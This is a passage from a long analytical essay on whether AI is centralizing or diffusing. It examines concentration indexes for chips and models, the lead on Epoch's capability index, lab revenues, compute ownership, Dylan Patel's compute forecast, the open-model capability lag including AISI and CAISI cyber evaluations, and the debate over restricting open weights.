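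That conclusion is probably right about chips, since different data would be unlikely to turn 90 percent into a modest share. It is less secure for models, because Akimitsu measures the chip steps by market share but the model layer by counts of releases and by traffic on OpenRouter. That traffic doesn't include ChatGPT subscriptions, and he calls the usage figure a proxy. If revenue replaced it, the model layer might no longer be the least concentrated.

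### Counting deals

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, counted relationships between organizations instead. They started with 36 model providers and searched Google for each one's partnerships, investments and acquisitions, month by month from November 2022, which yielded more than 13,000 public documents. A language model read each document and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. They checked 50 of these records by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could no longer check the sources for four others, and the last listed an established deal as proposed.

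The concentration measure counts only established ties between companies and treats repeat reports of the same tie within a month as one. A company's "market share" is its share of all the ties counted.

| Part of the map | Companies | HHI | Equal companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 | 0.835 | 80% |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 | 0.881 | 86% |
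| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 | 0.873 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 | 0.764 | 71% |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 83 | 0.780 | 73% |

On the agencies' scale, compute and hardware would score 540 and models 360, both far below 1,800. Yet Cen and colleagues call the supply chain highly concentrated. They compare the HHI with its value if all the companies had equal shares (the overall HHI is about 72 times that), and they cite the Gini and the top tenth's share. The invented market with 400 firms has the same pattern, with a few dozen busy companies followed by a very long tail of small ones.

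Cen and colleagues caution that their map counts relationships, so a tie worth billions weighs the same as a small software license. In February 2026, 31 documents covered Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, and another a deal of roughly $20 billion. The count is the same whichever figure is right. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

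The search method also affects the results. Most companies are on the map because they appeared in a document about one of the 36 providers, so those 36 have many ties and nearly all the others have few, which raises the Gini. But each query returned at most 15 results for a month, so OpenAI couldn't gain ties in proportion to its news coverage, which lowers the HHI. Because each tie has two parties, a company that took part in every deal would still hold only half of the total, so it makes little sense to compare this HHI with the agencies' threshold.

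Cen and colleagues also report that concentration is rising. From late 2022 to mid-2026, the Gini, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI all trended roughly upward. But when 1/HHI rises, the HHI falls, so concentration decreased on that measure. The invented market showed the same pattern when it grew from 100 firms to 400. It is safer to conclude only that the busiest tenth of companies takes a growing share of the deals and that there are more busy companies than before.

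The two studies also give very different figures for hardware, with 540 in the map and 4,174 to 10,000 for the chip steps that Akimitsu measured. The map pools 740 companies that do very different things, while Akimitsu measures individual steps where a buyer can't replace the supplier. The count for the model layer also depends on how the market is defined. The market has twenty or more sellers if any decent model can do the customer's job, but very few if the customer needs the best one.

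### Who has held the top spot

Epoch AI also combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, starting when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

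"Changed hands" is a little misleading, because the count is of models rather than companies. Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates lets readers reconstruct all 17 changes, the last being Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In eight of them, one OpenAI model replaced another. The other nine moved the lead from one company to another, always to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Over the 831 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had the top model for 668 days (about 80 percent), Anthropic for 124 and Google for 39.

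Some of these changes may not be real. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by about 0.3 points, but the margin of error on each score was several points. The website Globaia, using a later set of Epoch's scores, counts 12 changes of lead between labs since March 2023, so the lead seems to have kept moving after June. In November 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 ranked only second on a rival index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026).

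Outsiders have come close to the lead, but staying close seems to be harder than getting there. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of the lead with Grok 4 in July 2025. Meta had been about a point behind a year earlier. By July 2026 both were more than eight points behind, although they had released much better models in the meantime.

Google's position shows that the leading three aren't entirely secure either. By early August 2026, two Chinese companies had passed its best score of 154.6. Moonshot had scored 157.3 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and Alibaba had scored 156.4 with Qwen 3.8 Max. Both were still below the top score of 162.5. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models.

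### Revenue

Neither supply-chain study measures what the labs earn. The public figures are mostly run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. They are unaudited, and they make a company look bigger if it is growing fast or had a good month. When a sale goes through a cloud partner, one lab may count the customer's whole payment while another counts only its own share.

Bloomberg's August 2026 figure for Anthropic was the $65 billion already mentioned. Press reports put OpenAI's figure at more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. An increase of that size in six weeks would be extraordinary, so at least one of the OpenAI figures may be wrong or count something different.

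Even so, the figures allow a rough test. If Anthropic takes in $65 billion, OpenAI takes in $70 billion, and many tiny sellers share the rest of the market, the HHI stays above 1,800 until those sellers take in about $90 billion in total. With OpenAI at $40 billion, they would need about $75 billion. If a few big companies earned that money instead, the index would be higher. Finishing the calculation requires deciding how much of Google's and Microsoft's revenue to count, since both sell models inside other products. But an index based on revenue would very likely be several times the 490 obtained by counting models.

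The revenue figures also conflict with a simple version of the centralization argument, in which the best model collects most of the money. Anthropic had the top score for only 124 of those 831 days, yet by the summer of 2026 it was earning about as much as OpenAI, or more. Perhaps Epoch's index doesn't measure what customers pay for, or perhaps being close to the top is enough.

Anthropic's planned stock listing would require audited accounts. Those would settle its own figure and put some pressure on the way others report theirs.

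### What each camp makes of the counts

The diffusion camp treats the turnover as the main fact. It argues that a seven-week lead matters little and that customers who dislike one supplier can find another nearly as good. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) reported that the gap between the top two models shrank from 4.9 percent in 2023 to 0.7 percent in 2024, and that good models were coming from a growing number of developers. New companies also still arrive. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released models in July 2026 that scored about as well on Epoch's index as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier.

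The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead over other models really has fallen from 26 percent to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business and models are becoming a commodity. He is right to make this conditional, because percentages of a score on Epoch's scale have no special meaning. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its zero is arbitrary. Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 is about 3 percent, but it would be about 9 percent if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, with no change in the models.

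The centralization camp looks at which companies trade the lead. Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led Epoch's index. Amodei's version of this view allows for luck. In a February podcast interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), he said there was "a certain randomness" in how a few people end up leading these companies. Chance might determine which company is ahead in a given month, while costs limit how many can compete. Amodei runs one of the three, so he gains if customers and investors believe that few others can catch up.

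Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a buyer may be choosing among competing products that all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or sales platform. The article reviews other people's work and doesn't measure how common this is. Akimitsu's figures for memory, packaging and lithography support the argument for chips, but Akimitsu's cloud figure of 1,410 supports it less. Chip ownership is counted separately.

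Both camps can accept all of these numbers. Many organizations can build a good model, three companies have taken turns at the top, a few suppliers dominate the hardest steps of chipmaking, and two labs appear to earn very large sums, though no outsider has audited them. The camps weigh these facts differently because they have different people in mind. A customer choosing between models in 2026 has alternatives, which limit what any one lab can charge. Someone who wants to start a company to build the world's best model faces much worse odds, and so does a government that wants one of its own.

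## Estimates of who controls computing power

Building a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and academics were among the first to document that they lacked it. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large companies and elite universities had gained ground at these conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, while less prestigious universities had lost it. They attributed the shift to unequal access to compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that purely academic teams had become scarcer in the research that needed the most compute, especially work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

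Marciniak, who cites both papers, applies the point to academic freedom. Researchers may be formally free to investigate a frontier system but lack the means to do it. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academics were adopting open models trained by companies, which let them use systems they could not have built. That finding favors the diffusion camp's view. Both papers are now mostly of historical interest, because hardly anyone in 2026 expects a university to train a frontier model, and the current disagreement is about a divide among companies.

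### Owners, tenants and users

A company can own AI chips, rent them, or pay for answers from a model that runs on them. The owner decides who gets the chips when a contract runs out, and at what price. The tenant decides what the chips compute until then, while a customer who only buys answers makes neither decision.

Epoch AI has estimated both the ownership and the use of computing power in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but some were not yet running because data centers take time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total at about 16 million if installation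 takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data page. An Epoch AI post gives their share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. Google alone owns around a quarter of the world total, largely in chips of its own design. These figures are estimates, not a count of machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

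The labs' use of compute looks quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Lab | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
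| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the operating total if that was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million. On the same assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18 or 24 percent, while Epoch AI estimates their share at 15–20 percent. The rest of the world's AI compute goes to less advanced developers, companies that host open-weight models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its chips to choose the content and ads people see on Instagram.

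At the end of 2025, the two companies at the center of the August quarrel owned very little of the world's AI compute and used perhaps a fifth of it, which is a large share for two companies but falls short of control.

Renting computing power has risks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips into 2029, but after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI sells a competing model, and its owner could decide to take back the chips that a rival's service runs on. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are much firmer, but they require it to make minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

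Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. When Amazon runs an Anthropic model for Amazon's cloud customers, Anthropic books the revenue and pays for the chips, but it may not be able to move those chips to research. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from similar products and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each company's accounting and says this choice could shift the estimates by 10–25 percent.

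### Dylan Patel's projection, year by year

Dylan Patel made the boldest forecast of concentration on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. His figures are one analyst's estimates, some of them improvised in conversation, and no auditor has checked them. His count of Anthropic's gigawatts includes the chips Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's cloud customers.

In Patel's projection, OpenAI starts 2026 with 2 gigawatts of compute and Anthropic with slightly less. By the end of the year each has more than 5, and together they take about 30 percent of the compute installed worldwide in 2026. In 2027 they take 40 to 50 percent of that year's new compute, largely under contracts they have already signed. If the trend continues, by the end of 2028 they control "most of the usable flops in the world". Patel expects the world to install 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly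 70 in 2028.

Checking the conclusion also requires the world's stock of compute at the start of 2026, which he did not give. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that all the chips Epoch had counted needed over 10 gigawatts. That is probably too low for whole data centers. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the world's 16 to 20 million would need 18 to 22 gigawatts. The table below starts from 20 gigawatts, gives the two labs 45 percent of the new compute in 2027, and shows two possibilities for 2028.

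| Year | World adds (GW) | Two labs take | Two labs' total (GW) | World total (GW) | Two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| End of 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 | 50 | 26% |
| End of 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35.5 | 100 | 36% |
| End of 2028, labs take 70% | 70 | 70% | 84.5 | 170 | 50% |
| End of 2028, labs take half | 70 | 50% | 70.5 | 170 | 41% |

Whether the labs hold a majority of the world's compute at the end of 2028 depends on their share of the compute added that year. If that share stays at half, they will hold about two-fifths of the total. They will reach a majority only if it exceeds 70 percent.

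Patel would object that gigawatts understate the labs' position, because a watt installed in 2026 supports more computing than an older one. He says the latest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Epoch's newer data make the general point plausible. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on those data, says that from mid-2025 to mid-2026 the peak computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. But one of the newest chips, tested on Kimi K3, reached only about half the performance Epoch's formula predicted, according to the same report. Epoch expects a smaller jump from the next generation.

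If each year's new watts count for twice as much as the previous year's, which is a generous assumption, the labs need only about 55 percent of the 2028 additions to hold a majority of the total. However the years are weighted, a group that starts with a fifth of the total and never takes more than half of the additions can't end up with a majority, unless its new chips are better than everyone else's. "Most by the end of 2028" is therefore a forecast that two companies will buy well over half of everything the world installs that year.

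Several of the figures from the podcast don't fit together:

- Two labs that go from 2 gigawatts to just over 5 add about 6 gigawatts between them. That is 20 percent of 30 gigawatts, and 30 percent would put each lab at about 6.5. Patel also said that the labs had grown three- to fourfold, which would fit the higher figure.
- He agreed that the world will have over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. His yearly additions come to 150, so 50 would have to exist already, which is far above anything Epoch's counts suggest. With that starting point, the labs' share in the 70 percent case drops from 50 percent to 42.
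- Dwarkesh Patel extended the current trend by tripling each lab every year, to 6, 18 and then 54 gigawatts. This matches the projection well through 2027. In 2028, however, the two labs would have to add 72 gigawatts when the whole world adds 70.
- Dylan Patel said the labs would need 70 to 80 percent of the 2028 additions to reach 100 gigawatts together. On his own numbers they would need more than 90 percent. The claim works if the world adds 80 gigawatts that year, which he called the upper bound.

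None of this refutes his forecast, because the errors are the sort people make when they multiply aloud, and correcting them doesn't change its direction. In May, before the podcast, Epoch AI made a rougher version of the same calculation. If two labs that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute quadruple it every year while the world triples its own, their share doubles in two and a half years, passes half in a little over three (in 2029), and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch called this a naïve illustration. The two forecasts share their main assumption, that the labs go on growing faster than everyone else, so they confirm each other less than it might seem.

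The labs' own plans are more modest than the 70 percent case, in which each lab would have about 42 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI told investors in a spring memo that it expected a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027 and roughly 30 by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. In the same memo, OpenAI guessed that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, but it was trying to show investors that its rival was short of compute, and Anthropic has since signed much larger contracts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that these commitments now total $895.4 billion, about half of it due before December 2030. That half comes to a little over $100 billion a year, which pays for 7 to 11 gigawatts at the prices Patel quotes. Anthropic can sign more, and some of the money goes to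 equipment leases that may cost less per gigawatt, but its contracts so far don't put it on course for 42 gigawatts.

### Outbidding everyone else

Patel expects the labs to take so much computing power because a better model earns more from the same chips. By his figures, a megawatt that usually rents for $10–15 million a year has earned Anthropic as much as $50 million. A company that hosts an open-weight model covers its rent but earns far less.

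If such a host could earn $20 million from a megawatt, it would pay up to $20 million for it. Anthropic could offer $25 million, win the megawatt and still keep half of its $50 million. As the labs try to buy more of the market, they have to outbid companies with increasingly profitable uses for the chips, so the price rises. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million, $30 million or even $50 million per megawatt to take 70 percent of the compute in 2028. SpaceX has already rented out capacity at prices in that range. Patel estimates that at $40 million per megawatt, SpaceX would recover the cost of building the capacity in about a year.

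In the 70 percent case, the labs add 49 gigawatts in 2028. That new capacity alone would cost about $1.2 trillion a year at $25 million per megawatt, or about $2.5 trillion at $50 million. In Patel's most bullish case, the labs earn $100 million from each megawatt that serves customers. If they used 40 percent of their 84.5 gigawatts for that, they would take in about $3.4 trillion, enough to cover the new capacity at either price. That is more than a tenth of the size of the American economy today. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

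By November 2026, Anthropic had published its accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public, so part of Patel's estimate could be checked. Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. Patel's figures of $50 million in revenue on $10–15 million in costs imply between $3 and $5, so he was, if anything, cautious about how profitable it is to serve Claude.

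But serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Patel had put the serving share at 40 percent for the labs in general. He had also predicted that the labs would keep shifting compute from customers to research, a view he called unusual, and the accounts support that prediction.

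Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute overall in the second quarter and $1.70 in the third. At Patel's usual prices, $1.70 works out to revenue of between $17 million and $26 million per megawatt, about the least he thinks the labs must pay to take most of the market. So Anthropic can afford some very expensive compute as long as most of its chips come from older, cheaper contracts, but it could not pay such prices for all its compute, at least on its 2026 revenue.

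The third quarter was an early example. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, The Tribune reports. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, without which Anthropic would have stayed in profit. Its revenue growth also slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of the year, and notes that nobody outside the company can tell whether demand is nearing saturation or has only paused. If Anthropic is short of compute, as it says, its growth may have slowed only because it had no more capacity to sell.

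### What could slow the labs down

Patel himself named several limits and sounded as though he hoped they would hold. One is the political brake described earlier, because a lab that can't release its best model earns less per megawatt. In August he complained that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and had not released its newest model, Astra. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out on September 3. Another limit is local opposition to data centers, which could make compute scarcer and more expensive.

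Capital is another limit. Patel's firm projects that companies will spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029 and borrow some $5 trillion of it. Borrowing on that scale would raise interest rates for everyone, including the AI companies. The big cloud companies used to pay for construction out of profits, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on it than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two views are compatible because Epoch was writing about what will stop the labs first and Patel about the rest of the decade.

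Patel doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would rent out so much of their capacity at any price. He thinks Meta and SpaceX are the only plausible third contenders, because they build data centers before they have a customer and can decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. Google's behavior so far doesn't fit this doubt very well, since it has promised at least $114.5 billion worth of compute to Anthropic, a competitor. A lab owned by a compute provider may still get less compute than the provider's biggest customer.

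Most builders can't wait to sell the way Meta or SpaceX can. Banks won't lend to them until a customer has signed, so they sell early and cheaply. Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, which helps labs that sign early. The very high prices therefore apply to only a small part of the market and may be a poor guide to what the labs would pay for most of their compute.

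The shortage might end. Dwarkesh Patel asked why nobody was spending more on chip factories, when by his rough estimate a $6 billion investment could eventually lead to over a trillion dollars of AI revenue. Dylan Patel answered that the supply chain reacts slowly. The machines that print the most advanced chips need mirrors from Carl Zeiss, which had only recently accepted that it must make enough of them for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. If suppliers eventually overshoot demand, compute will get cheaper and it will matter less who can bid the most for it.

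### Smaller clouds and smaller requirements

The diffusion camp can also use Patel's prices to support its case. If anyone who can rent chips can profitably host an open-weight model, thousands of companies can bid against the labs for compute. Patel says this demand has already started to push the price per megawatt above the usual $10–15 million. The labs can still win any particular megawatt, but open models raise the price they pay.

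Nvidia also has a reason to keep the market from narrowing to a few buyers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, whereas most smaller cloud companies depend on Nvidia's. Nvidia has invested in several of these smaller companies, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a promise is very valuable to a company that must show lenders a committed customer before it can build. As a result, more companies own compute than otherwise would have.

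The number of owners can grow without the number of users growing. Anthropic's filing lists a contract worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and another of about $41.3 billion with Lambda, and Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April. All three clouds that Nvidia helped to finance therefore rent to the same lab. Someone who measures concentration by ownership will count these clouds as evidence of diffusion, but someone who measures it by use will attribute much of their capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic may even benefit from having many suppliers, since no single one can shut it down.

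The camp's better argument is that a good model needs little compute. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. The main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts. If the trend holds, a developer could match it with about 22 megawatts two years later and about 7 the year after. Any of the leading Chinese labs could run training of that size today with a fraction of its chips.

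China is a good test of this argument because it has little compute. Dylan Patel says less than 10 percent of the world's new AI compute goes there and about 70 percent goes to the United States. He expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028. It might add 50 in 2029, but he thinks those would be worth only about 20 gigawatts of American chips. But he also says the difference in compute "doesn't matter that much" right now.

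He expects a lead in compute to matter more later. For now, a rival can skip most of the experiments and copy the finished model, whose development takes only about a tenth of a leading lab's compute. If AI systems start to run the experiments themselves, the lab with the most compute will get the most research done, and each efficiency gain will let it do more with the same chips. The threefold yearly saving helps the leader as much as anyone. It favors diffusion if people are content with last year's capability at a third of the price, and centralization if they will pay much more for this year's.

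## How far open models trail the closed ones

Open-weight models are among the diffusion camp's best evidence, but how much they spread power depends partly on how capable they are. Researchers usually express this as a capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates since late 2025 range from about three to eight months.

### Turning scores into months

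The simplest method takes an open model's score on some test, finds the date when a closed model first scored as high, and counts the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method in June with the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the calculation doesn't use that score. The lag is the age of the capability that open models have just matched, so it doesn't tell us when they will match today's best.

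Epoch AI compares open and closed models for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averages the results. To allow for measurement error, it refits its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits.

That allowance can change the measured lag a good deal. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on a strict reading Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score has a margin of error of several points. If the refits can't separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December, but can separate it from the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on February 5, the lag is measured from that date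 and is two and a half months.

Epoch finds that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months over the period, or six if the open model's score has to be higher outright. The average difference in scores is 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

### Tests the developers hadn't seen

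In hacking, the lag has immediate consequences because defenders can use it to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

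AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network result less than the other result because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them.

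The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attack on the network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own report compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two sides chose different tests. DeepSeek's numbers seem to be genuine, since CAISI reproduced its result on one public science test, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent against 78 for GPT-5.5.

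CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in an American lead, but it says it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. To combine them, it treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same month, scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds. It would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

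Epoch gives two reasons why its average may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading labs also sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the real lag is three months longer than the gap between release dates.

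Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two later estimates of the lag, both longer than its general average. In September, open models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills.

| Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, from January 2023 | 3 months |
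| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, from January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

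These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag on cyber had narrowed, and Epoch's later cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests. We can say with more confidence that open models look closest to the frontier on general indexes made up mostly of public tests, and that the lag is roughly twice as long on some new or private tests.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for web page design and other front-end coding. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and it cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8.

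In Epoch's May index scores, the first closed model above K3's 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5. That would put K3 a little over four months behind, about the same as its predecessors, though Epoch revises its scores and K3's comes from a different edition.

K3's cyber results were much weaker. AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together in July on 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On AISI's simulated network, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so attacking it is much easier than breaking into a well-run company, but a small company with poor security has reason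 to worry.

The two institutes called these results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Axios's headline was therefore too strong, but the article also makes a better argument. K3 can push down the American labs' prices without being the best model in the world, because many customers will accept a model close to the frontier if they can run it themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue came from. Dylan Patel, a co-author, evidently doesn't think that good open models rule out his forecast about the two closed labs' compute.

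### The letter and Amodei's reply

K3 prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open models, and the industry responded with an open letter on July 24. At first, 25 companies and groups signed it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Axios reports that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, by Willison's count (2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and more than 270 a day later, according to Microsoft, which hosts it.

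Microsoft's signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes almost all of the diffusion camp's arguments. It says open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. It argues that they also protect customers from being locked in to one supplier, and create competition among model developers, clouds and chipmakers, which keeps the gains from collecting "in a few hands". The statement admits that nobody can recall a model after release, but argues that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. It asks the government to widen access to compute, fund shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

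Shepard (2026) notes that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot, and that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. Many signatories have similar interests. AMD and Intel sell chips, CoreWeave and Lambda rent them out, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for a fee. Baker's firm, Atreides Management, also signed. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they make the 270 signatures weaker evidence of independent agreement, because a large share of the signatories would earn more if the letter succeeded.

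Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website, conceding more than his critics expected. He denied wanting a ban and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

He doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model, for example, might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. He didn't claim to know the answer and wanted tests before release to settle it.

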